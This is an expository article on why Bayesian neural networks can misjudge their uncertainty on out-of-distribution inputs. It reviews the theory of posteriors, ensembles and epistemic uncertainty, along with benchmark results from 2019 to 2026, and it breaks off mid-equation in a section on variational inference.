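# Why Bayesian neural networks can misjudge their uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs

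## Bayesian neural networks and why they are expected to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, instead of one fixed value for each. Its prediction is an average over many networks that all fit the training data. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the idea in the 1990s, and much of its appeal since then has come from the expectation that BNNs will recognise unfamiliar inputs.

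An ordinary image classifier divides its probability among the classes in its training set, whatever picture it receives. It often puts nearly all of that probability on one class even when the picture belongs to none of them. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes typical deep networks as highly overconfident on inputs very different from their training data. Averaging over many networks is usually expected to help, because networks that agree on familiar pictures may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Experiments between 2019 and 2021 first supported this reasoning and then cast doubt on it.

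### Prior, likelihood, posterior and average

Write $w$ for all the weights of a network, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. The network turns $x$ into a probability for each possible label, $p(y \mid x, w)$. Read as a function of $w$, with the observed data fixed, this expression is the likelihood: it measures how well a given weight setting accounts for the labels in the training set. The prior, $p(w)$, is the distribution over weights that the modeller assumes before seeing any data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, independent for each weight. For a training set $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ inputs with their labels, Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

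$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\, p(w)}{\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w')\, p(w')\, dw'}$$

The denominator only makes the total probability equal one. For a new input $x$, the Bayesian model average is then

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

so that every possible network contributes its prediction in proportion to its posterior probability.

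The training data affect the posterior only through the network's outputs at the training inputs $x_i$. Two weight settings that give identical outputs at all of those inputs have the same likelihood, even if their outputs differ widely everywhere else. The ratio of their posterior densities therefore equals the ratio of their prior densities, so only the prior can favour one setting's predictions away from the training inputs over the other's.

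In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) stress that a prior over weights has meaning only in combination with the network's architecture, which turns a distribution over weights into a distribution over functions from inputs to outputs. A modeller who chooses a seemingly innocuous Gaussian prior for the weights therefore also chooses a distribution over what the network does far from the data, usually without examining that distribution.

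### One network, several networks, all networks

Ordinary training keeps a single weight setting. The MAP solution (for "maximum a posteriori") is the setting with the highest posterior density:

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \left[ \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \log p(w) \right]$$

With a Gaussian prior, $\log p(w)$ is a constant minus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. This multiple is the weight decay penalty, so standard training with weight decay approximates the MAP solution. Wilson and Izmailov describe this practice as a very crude form of Bayesian inference that represents the whole posterior by a single point. The approximation loses little if the posterior is sharply peaked. But modern networks have far more weights than the data can determine, and many quite different settings fit about equally well, so predictions averaged over the posterior can differ from those of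 a single network.

A deep ensemble falls between the two. It averages the predictions of several networks, typically five to ten, that share an architecture and training data and differ only in the random seeds that set their initial weights and the order of the examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the method for estimating uncertainty and presented it as a non-Bayesian alternative. Wilson and Izmailov argued that it does approximate Bayesian averaging. Separately trained networks end up in different "basins", regions of good fit with poor fit between them, and so cover parts of the posterior that differ in what they predict. In a small regression problem where they could compute the Bayesian average almost exactly, an ensemble of 50 networks matched it well, while a popular approximation confined to one basin was extremely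 overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data.

How far this carries over to images is less clear. Seligmann and colleagues compared methods against a near-exact posterior on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that modern one-basin methods came closer to it than deep ensembles did. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that an ensemble's disagreement reflects only the randomness of training. It leaves out the uncertainty from having collected one training set and not another, although the randomness of training was the larger of the two in their experiments. A deep ensemble is a useful stand-in for the Bayesian average, but the posterior may not share its successes or failures.

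### Approximating the posterior

The integral in the Bayesian model average runs over thousands or millions of weights and has no closed form, so every practical BNN approximates it. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout keeps randomly switching off units after training and averages several passes through the network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) justified this as approximate Bayesian inference. The Laplace approximation finds the MAP solution and fits a Gaussian around it, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss curves there. Stochastic-gradient sampling adds scaled noise to ordinary training steps, so the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at one point.

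Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is much more accurate than simpler approximations but needs far more computation. It uses gradients to propose long moves through weight space, and its samples approach the true posterior as the run continues. The form most relevant to neural networks computes each gradient over the entire training set. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) applied it to modern networks by spreading the work over hundreds of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

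HMC's extra computation helps identify why a BNN does badly on unfamiliar inputs. A variational network's failure could always be due to its approximation of the posterior. But if HMC does badly even with good samples, the problem is in the model itself: the prior, the architecture or the likelihood.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An averaged prediction of 50% for each of two classes can arise in very different ways. Every network may find the picture ambiguous, or half the networks may be certain of one class and half of the other. A standard decomposition, which Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived for a family of BNNs, separates these cases. It uses entropy, $\mathrm{H}[p] = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$, which measures in bits how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

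$$\underbrace{\mathrm{H}\big[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[\mathrm{H}[p(y \mid x, w)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{I}(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty arises because the input does not fully determine the label, and the formula measures it as the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which network is right. The formula measures it as the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is the number of bits one would expect to learn about the label by learning the correct weights. To estimate this in practice, one samples networks from the posterior, computes the entropy of their averaged prediction, and subtracts the average of their separate entropies. The same calculation works for the members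 of a deep ensemble.

The table illustrates this with two networks and two classes. Each pair gives the probabilities of class 1 and class 2.

| Network A | Network B | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 50% / 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
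| 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is the same in three of the four cases, so only the decomposition distinguishes them. When both networks are certain of the same class, every entry is zero, whether the picture is an ordinary member of the class or something neither network has encountered. No term in the formula compares the input with the training data, so unfamiliarity can show up only by making the networks' predictions differ.

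*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions both the use of mutual information and the idea that the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total. One complaint, repeated in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), is that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. If the posterior treats every probability of class 1 between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit when two networks predict opposite classes with certainty. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends the measure because it captures how much further data could reduce the uncertainty, and points to its good empirical record. The dispute is a reason for caution about small differences between scores. The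 problem in the last line of the table would remain with any other measure of disagreement, because there is no disagreement to measure when the networks agree.

### What "out-of-distribution" covers

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely or impossible under the distribution that produced the training inputs. They add that the term has no universal mathematical definition, and in practice it covers situations that require opposite behaviour.

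In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes the training data as drawn from $p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and the test data from $p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. Researchers can produce such a shift by adding noise, blur or fog to ordinary test images. In a domain shift, the test images come from a different but related source. The standard example is a model trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A blurred 7 and a 7 on a front door are both still 7s, so each has a correct label that the model can predict.

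An input may also belong to a class that the network has no label for. If a network whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" is shown an aeroplane, any label it chooses will be wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the common term for this, semantic shift.

When the inputs change, one might want a model to still predict well, to have its stated confidence still match how often it is right, or to flag the change. These goals can conflict. For the blurred 7, the best prediction is a confident "7", but flagging the image as abnormal counts as a success for a detector. Li and colleagues point out that designers build image networks so that their predictions stay constant under harmless changes, such as moving an object across the frame. Using those predictions to detect such changes works against the design.

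Each aim has its own metrics. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the class with the highest probability is correct. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, and it punishes confident mistakes severely: a probability of 0.9 on the right answer costs about 0.1 (in natural logarithms), a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Its usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by their confidence and averages the gap within each bin:

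$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\, \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \,\big|$$

A model that assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on foggy images and is right on 60% of them has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.3 on those images. A low ECE doesn't prove that a model is useful. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives each class 10% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the classes apart. Seligmann and colleagues also report a signed version of ECE, which omits the absolute value to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

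OOD detection means deciding from a score whether an input is out-of-distribution, and it needs a different kind of metric. The score might be the mutual information, the total entropy, or one minus the highest class probability. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a badly miscalibrated model can still achieve a perfect AUROC if every OOD input scores higher than every ordinary one. For images of unknown classes, AUROC is often the main metric available, because accuracy, log-likelihood and ECE all require a correct label.

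*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports modest AUROCs with mutual information as the score, between 0.61 and 0.64 for four variational BNNs and 0.66 for a deep ensemble. A single deterministic network got exactly 0.50 because it gives only one prediction per input, so there is no disagreement to measure and every input gets the same score. Replacing mutual information with the standard deviation of the predictions changed no figure by more than 0.005, which suggests that the choice of measure mattered little for these models.

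### The expectation as an argument

The case for expecting BNNs to recognise unfamiliar inputs usually appears as a sentence or two of motivation. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. Many different networks fit the training data, and the posterior spreads its probability over them.
2. Those networks make nearly the same predictions on inputs that resemble the training data.
3. On inputs that do not resemble the training data, their predictions differ.
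4. Therefore the Bayesian model average is confident near the training data and uncertain away from it, and its epistemic uncertainty can serve to detect OOD inputs.

Premise 1 is plausible for large networks, for the reasons Wilson and Izmailov give, but it weakens as data accumulate. With enough photographs of cats and dogs, the posterior contracts and epistemic uncertainty fades. Li and colleagues point out that a test for OOD inputs based on epistemic uncertainty would find none in that limit, even though a photograph of an aeroplane would still be OOD. Premise 2 comes from the likelihood, which penalises any network that misses the training labels, and from some smoothness, which extends the networks' agreement at the training points to nearby inputs.

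Premise 3 has no comparable support. Wilson and Izmailov appeal to curve fitting, where a greater variety of solutions remains possible further from the data. This is often true of curves, but it depends on the family of functions and the prior over them, and Bayes' rule does not guarantee it. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a model class of only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Data from a limited region are enough to show that $g$ is the true function, which removes epistemic uncertainty everywhere, including in regions with no data. Although the inference is correct, the model then has no way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

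A neural network can represent many more than two functions, including functions that disagree far from the data. The prior determines how much posterior probability these functions receive, so flexibility alone does not ensure high uncertainty there. In Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on functions, certain choices of prior do guarantee that uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

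Much work has nevertheless relied on this expectation. Deep ensembles did best on a 2019 benchmark of shifted images, which encouraged it. D'Angelo and Henning list seven papers from 2017 to 2021, one co-written by each of them, that introduced new methods of approximate inference and tested them on OOD benchmarks. This created the impression that the true posterior must be a good detector. In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell and colleagues (2022) built a detector directly on this expectation. They found that, on synthetic images, epistemic uncertainty tended to be lower for the kinds of image that the training set represented well.

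The practice continues in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which scores BNNs by how well their epistemic uncertainty separates pictures of clothing from Japanese characters, and records of intensive-care patients from those of newborns. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) is more cautious and calls high epistemic uncertainty on OOD inputs a hypothesis. Its new scores compare the networks' raw outputs before they are converted into probabilities. In a range of tests, these scores did markedly better than mutual information but only matched predictive entropy, which does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. A July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg's *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still introduces Bayesian detectors by saying that OOD inputs are "precisely where epistemic uncertainty should be highest".

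### Three ways it can fail

Premise 3 is false when the networks in the posterior give similar predictions far from the data, and their average is confident without justification. The two-function example is the simplest case. Averaging can produce a similar effect. Kirsch trained 24 large networks on CIFAR-10, sorted them into groups, and measured how much the groups' average predictions disagreed on SVHN. As the groups grew, the disagreement collapsed and the AUROC slowly declined. Kirsch suspects that wide networks do some of this averaging internally. In wider networks trained on MNIST, mutual information did shrink, but the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly. A drop in disagreement therefore harms detection only if the drop is larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, or if it makes the two harder to rank against each other.

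A corrupted image that is still recognisable may make the networks disagree for reasons unrelated to what it shows. Premise 3 can then be true even though the averaged prediction misses the correct label. Izmailov and colleagues found that BNNs sampled with HMC were less accurate than a single MAP network on many corrupted images, despite being more accurate on clean ones from CIFAR-10. Higher uncertainty would help if the aim were to flag such images, but it doesn't make up for misclassifying an image that a simpler model classifies correctly.

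Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty about which label applies is different from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Label uncertainty can therefore be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a photograph containing both animals is familiar, but its label is rightly uncertain. An aeroplane is unfamiliar, but it may share whatever features separate dogs from cats, in which case every network in the posterior confidently labels it "dog". The networks disagree too little about the aeroplane, but making them disagree more about aeroplanes would not remove the doubt about the photograph of both animals.

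## Approximate Bayesian methods on shifted images, 2019 to 2026

Much of the early confidence in Bayesian methods under shift comes from one benchmark. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) compared seven ways of estimating uncertainty on data that differed increasingly from the training set. All the Bayesian methods it tested were approximations, as were those in nearly all later comparisons, which limits what we can conclude from these studies about BNNs themselves.

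### The 2019 benchmark

The image tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ovadia and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images with 16 kinds of distortion assembled by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, including several sorts of noise and blur. Applying each distortion at five levels of intensity produced 80 altered copies of each test set. For MNIST, they rotated the digits or shifted them sideways. They also tested the networks on classes absent from their training data, using letters for the MNIST network and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 one.

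The study compared a single ordinary network, the baseline, with six other methods. Five were a deep ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, and versions of the last two that reduce computation by treating only the final layer as uncertain. The sixth, temperature scaling, is not Bayesian. It divides a trained network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out, unshifted data.

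Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method as the shift grew. Seligmann and colleagues later measured this decline on CIFAR-10 images at several levels of corruption, using a network of the same depth. A single network's accuracy fell from 92.5% on clean images to 87.2%, 80.5% and 68.9% at levels 1, 3 and 5, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.045 to 0.217. Over the same range, a deep ensemble's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 73.3%, and its ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.075.

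The 2019 results show the same pattern across more methods. The table gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each method's ECE across the 80 altered test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | median | upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | median | upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
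| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run | not run |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage is clearest in the upper quartiles, where its error is between a third and two fifths of the single network's. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network, and neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or heavy shift, so size alone does not explain the advantage. An ensemble of five members gave most of the benefit of fifty.

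Variational inference is harder to rank. On MNIST it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits and yet did best by a wide margin once the digits were well out of position. On CIFAR-10 its standing depended on how severe the shift was. One can see this in the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_{y} \big(p(y \mid x) - \mathbb{1}[y = y_{\text{true}}]\big)^2$$

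Lower scores are better, and guessing 10% for each of ten classes scores 0.9. At the lower quartile, variational inference was slightly worse than the single network, scoring 0.250 against 0.243. At the upper quartile it was better, scoring 0.604 against 0.747, and only the ensemble beat it, with 0.572. Variational inference was difficult to get working on larger problems. There is no ImageNet result for the full method, and on a set of 37 million online advertisements it performed so badly that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of their plots.

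Some of the difference under shift on CIFAR-10 may come from changes to the network's architecture. The variational model had a distribution on only one layer in each block, a different activation function and no batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activity inside the network. These changes were made to get variational inference to work in a deep network. Later work found that batch normalisation mattered a good deal.

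Monte Carlo dropout did well on calibration but did not always make better predictions. On ImageNet, its median ECE was less than half the single network's, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalises a model for failing to pick out the right class.

### Calibration on ordinary data does not carry over

Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on ordinary test images usually did not predict calibration on shifted ones, so practitioners could not assume that a model tuned on the former would be reliable on the latter. Temperature scaling is the obvious example, because its only purpose is to calibrate a model on ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was lower than the ensemble's at the lower quartile (0.022 versus 0.031) but higher at the upper quartile (0.180 versus 0.110). On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, nearly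 every other method except the unmodified network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. On the advertising data, temperature scaling did worse than the unmodified network.

Temperature scaling fits one correction to the mistakes that a network makes on familiar inputs, then applies it to every input. An ensemble's confidence can adjust to each image, because its members may make different predictions for a badly blurred picture. The case for BNNs relies on this mechanism, which worked here.

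Results were worse on unknown classes. Most methods trained on digits made confident predictions when tested on letters; variational inference was the most uncertain. When the CIFAR-10 networks were tested on house numbers, temperature scaling, which is not Bayesian, gave the highest entropy. In another test, networks trained on ten classes of bacterial DNA were tested on those classes mixed with sixty unknown ones. The ensemble did best, but even its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

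Ovadia and colleagues judged that both methods that approximate the posterior only in the last layer did worse than the plain network on shifted images and on images of house numbers. These methods keep the lower layers fixed at prediction time, and those layers determine which features of a corrupted image reach the last layer.

### Shifts from real applications

Artificial noise is convenient because one can turn it up gradually, but few deployed models fail because somebody has added a controlled amount of it. In 2023 Seligmann and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer methods on WILDS, a collection of ten datasets in which the shift comes from the application itself. Four of the tasks they used involve images:

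- iWildCam asks for the animal species, out of 182, in photographs from automatic cameras. The test photographs come from cameras in new locations.
- FMoW asks for the type of building or land use, out of 62, in satellite images. The test images come from different years, and the score is for the region of the world where the model does worst.
- RxRx1 asks which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell has received. The test images come from new experimental batches.
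- PovertyMap asks for a numerical index of household wealth in Africa from satellite images.

For the classification tasks, Seligmann and colleagues measured calibration with their signed version of the ECE:

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)$$

The signed calibration error is overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. Unlike ECE, it does not take the absolute value of the error in each bin, so the choice of bins does not affect it and opposite errors can cancel. One of the models tested had an ECE of 0.084 on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images but a signed error of only −0.017. Such cases were rare, because most models erred in the same direction on nearly all their predictions.

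The table gives results on the shifted test sets. SWAG, which the 2019 benchmark did not include, fits a Gaussian to the weights from the final epochs of training. Bayes by Backprop is variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight. In this table, Bayes by Backprop and the Laplace approximation cover only the last layer. The iWildCam score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare and common species equally.

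| Method | iWildCam F1 | sECE | FMoW accuracy | sECE | RxRx1 accuracy | sECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 0.280 | −0.140 | 31.0% | −0.526 | 8.3% | −0.262 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.274 | −0.138 | 30.7% | −0.520 | 8.3% | −0.288 |
| SWAG | 0.302 | −0.117 | 30.8% | −0.500 | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.282 | −0.093 | 30.6% | −0.448 | 3.8% | −0.045 |
| Laplace | 0.270 | −0.052 | 21.2% | −0.590 | 1.0% | −0.099 |
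| Deep ensemble | 0.312 | −0.015 | 34.2% | −0.271 | 12.2% | −0.061 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 0.337 | −0.033 | 33.8% | −0.270 | 12.6% | −0.078 |

Every calibration entry is negative. On FMoW's worst region, the single network was right 31% of the time but about 84% confident on average. Dropout and SWAG hardly changed that. The deep ensemble lowered average confidence to about 61%, a large improvement but still nearly twice its accuracy. Across all four image tasks, the only models that were not overconfident under shift were two ensembles on iWildCam, one of Laplace models and one of a newer variational method.

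A nearly useless model could also have a good calibration figure. The same variational method, run singly on RxRx1, had a signed calibration error of −0.009 but an accuracy of 0.3%. The Laplace approximation's accuracy on this task was 1%, partly because only ten networks were drawn from the approximate posterior. Drawing 100 raised it to 6.1%, still below the single network's accuracy.

PovertyMap needed a different measure because its answers are numbers. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time, so Seligmann and colleagues averaged the difference between the observed and stated rates over ten interval levels. On average, the single network's intervals contained the true value 38 percentage points less often than they should have, and the deep ensemble's 28 points less often. The best figure, 21 points, came from a variational method that learns several alternative rescalings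 of each layer's weights, which makes it something like an ensemble inside one network.

Much of the overconfidence on RxRx1 and PovertyMap was already present on in-distribution data. The single network's signed error went from −0.232 on familiar batches to −0.262 on new ones in RxRx1, and from −0.348 to −0.382 in PovertyMap. On corrupted CIFAR-10, by contrast, it went from −0.045 to −0.217. When an approximate BNN improves calibration on a WILDS test set, the improvement may therefore come more from correcting ordinary overfitting than from detecting the shift.

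Ensembling helped most reliably on the image tasks, even though on three of the four all members started from the same pretrained weights and initially differed only in a new final layer. Using Bayesian models as the members added little further benefit. Ensembling reliably lowers confidence, which helps only if confidence was too high. On clean CIFAR-10 images, SWAG was already underconfident by 0.042, and an ensemble of SWAG models was underconfident by 0.099.

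### Where ensembling failed

Seligmann and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model DistilBERT on two text tasks from WILDS. They describe this as fine-tuning large transformers, though DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT and much smaller than the language models of 2026. One task was to recognise toxic comments, scored on the demographic group where the model did worst. The other was to predict the star ratings of product reviews by new reviewers, scored on the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy.

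Ensembling made almost no difference here. A single network scored 42.0% on the worst group of comments and a deep ensemble scored 41.9%, with signed errors of −0.353 and −0.349. Both accuracies are below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, although the same models were right on 91.6% of comments overall. On the reviews, both scored 45.3%.

The suggested explanation is that fine-tuning starts every ensemble member at the same pretrained point and all of them settle in the same basin, so they make nearly the same predictions. This is plausible but incomplete, since the image networks also shared a starting point and their ensembles did help. Seligmann and colleagues ruled out shorter training as an alternative explanation, because the comment model received 84,000 weight updates, not far from the 97,000 on iWildCam. They attribute the failure to the task and the architecture,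 and acknowledge that it might be peculiar to DistilBERT.

Bayes by Backprop, applied to the last layer, did much better on accuracy and made the best predictions on these shifted inputs, with 53.7% on the worst group of comments and 52.7% on the reviews. But it was no better calibrated and was among the most overconfident methods. Its signed error on the reviews was −0.154, more than twice the single network's −0.067.

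### Hospital images and batch normalisation

WILDS also contains Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. A model that does well on images from the hospitals it was trained on can do much worse on those from a new one. Seligmann and colleagues tried some methods on Camelyon17 but then set it aside as a test of uncertainty under shift, because much of the drop in performance had a more ordinary cause.

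Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each internal signal and divides by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch of images, but at test time it normally uses running averages stored during training. If a new hospital's images differ systematically in appearance, the stored averages no longer fit, and every later layer receives signals on the wrong scale. When Seligmann and colleagues computed the averages from each test batch instead, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals disappeared, as did the large variation between training runs.

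With this remedy, the prediction for one image depends on which others are in its batch. But the remedy also shows that a comparison on Camelyon17 would mostly have ranked methods by how they handle stale averages, which has little to do with the posterior. BNNs have an additional problem with stored averages because the right averages depend on the weights, so each network drawn from the posterior needs its own. Wilson and Izmailov recalculated them for every draw, while Seligmann and colleagues avoided stored averages in all their experiments.

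### The 2026 comparison on ImageNet

The most recent broad comparison tests detection of unknown classes. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared a single network with 23 other methods on ImageNet and 26 on CIFAR-10 in *probly*, a paper that introduces a software package of the same name. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, fine-tuned from pretrained weights. For each method, they scored images with the measure of epistemic uncertainty that its inventors had proposed, and averaged AUROC over three runs.

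The near-OOD images came from two sets. One contained classes that closely resemble ImageNet's, and the other contained 5,879 pictures that its makers had individually checked to make sure no ImageNet class appeared in them. The far-OOD images were wildlife photographs from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures.

| Method | ImageNet: near | far | CIFAR-10: near | far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
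| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Variational BNN | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal BNN | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.872 | 0.898 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The variational BNN did not beat the single network in any column, even though the single network's score can come only from its one predicted distribution. Temperature scaling, which adjusts one number, did better than the single network. The deep ensemble improved on the single network in every column, though by only 0.006 on near ImageNet images.

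The credal methods in the last two rows represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of one distribution over networks. In the Bayesian version, the modeller updates several candidate priors to get a set of posteriors. On near ImageNet images, this raised the AUROC from the variational BNN's 0.748 to 0.800. Part of that gain may come from combining several models rather than from the variety of priors, since a plain deep ensemble achieves about two thirds of it. The credal wrapper, which is also built on ensembling, did best or nearly best in every column.

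Another task in the same study was selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs. The score is its accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over different rates of declining. On ImageNet the variational BNN scored 0.930 and the single network 0.927. The BNN's uncertainty was slightly more useful than the single network's for predicting mistakes on familiar classes, though it was less useful for detecting unfamiliar classes. On CIFAR-10 the BNN did worse than the single network on both tasks.

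### Recent gains under noise

Some newer approximations have done well on corrupted inputs. In *Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs*, Keripale, Thiagarajan and Ghosh (2026) studied networks that classify three-dimensional shapes and give the same answer when a shape is rotated. Each filter in these networks is a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. They put a distribution only on the coefficients, so every network drawn from the approximate posterior keeps this rotational symmetry.

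The Bayesian network and an ordinary counterpart were trained on clean computer models of furniture and other household objects in ten classes, then tested on 908 objects with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. Their accuracy was similar up to a noise level of 0.4, with the ordinary network marginally ahead at 0.1. Their accuracy diverged at higher levels, and at 0.9, the highest, the Bayesian network classified 81.83% of the objects correctly and the ordinary one 75.66%.

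A gap of six points is too large to be explained by the choice of 908 objects, but averaging over networks may not have caused it. By default the model predicts with the mean of each coefficient's distribution, which is a single network, and draws samples only when a user asks for uncertainty estimates. If the accuracy figures follow that default, the benefit came from training with random weights, which discourages solutions that depend on exact values. Keripale and colleagues attribute the gain to this kind of regularisation. They also report good calibration, with an ECE of 0.026, but only for clean objects.

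The method in *Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) starts from a trained network, nudges its weights in a random direction, takes a few training steps to recover a good fit, and repeats. A second network then learns to generate new weights along the resulting paths. The results under shift were mixed. On rotated MNIST digits, log-likelihood was comparable to the alternatives up to 30 degrees but declined beyond that. On CIFAR-10, the method was competitive for some of the fifteen corruptions.

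Their comparison with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 is not strong evidence that the new method would beat a good ensemble, because the ensemble in the comparison was weak. On clean images, that ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 1.55 and the new method 0.70, where lower is better. Seligmann and colleagues' deep ensemble, which used a different network, scored 0.17 on the same images.

### Why a good score is not evidence about the posterior

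It would be natural to add up the favourable results and conclude that Bayesian averaging helps under covariate shift. But several of these methods do not even aim at the posterior that Bayes' rule defines. Variational inference looks for a distribution $q(w)$ that fits the training labels without straying too far from the prior. In practice many people weaken the second requirement by a factor $\lambda$ and minimise

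$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[-\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

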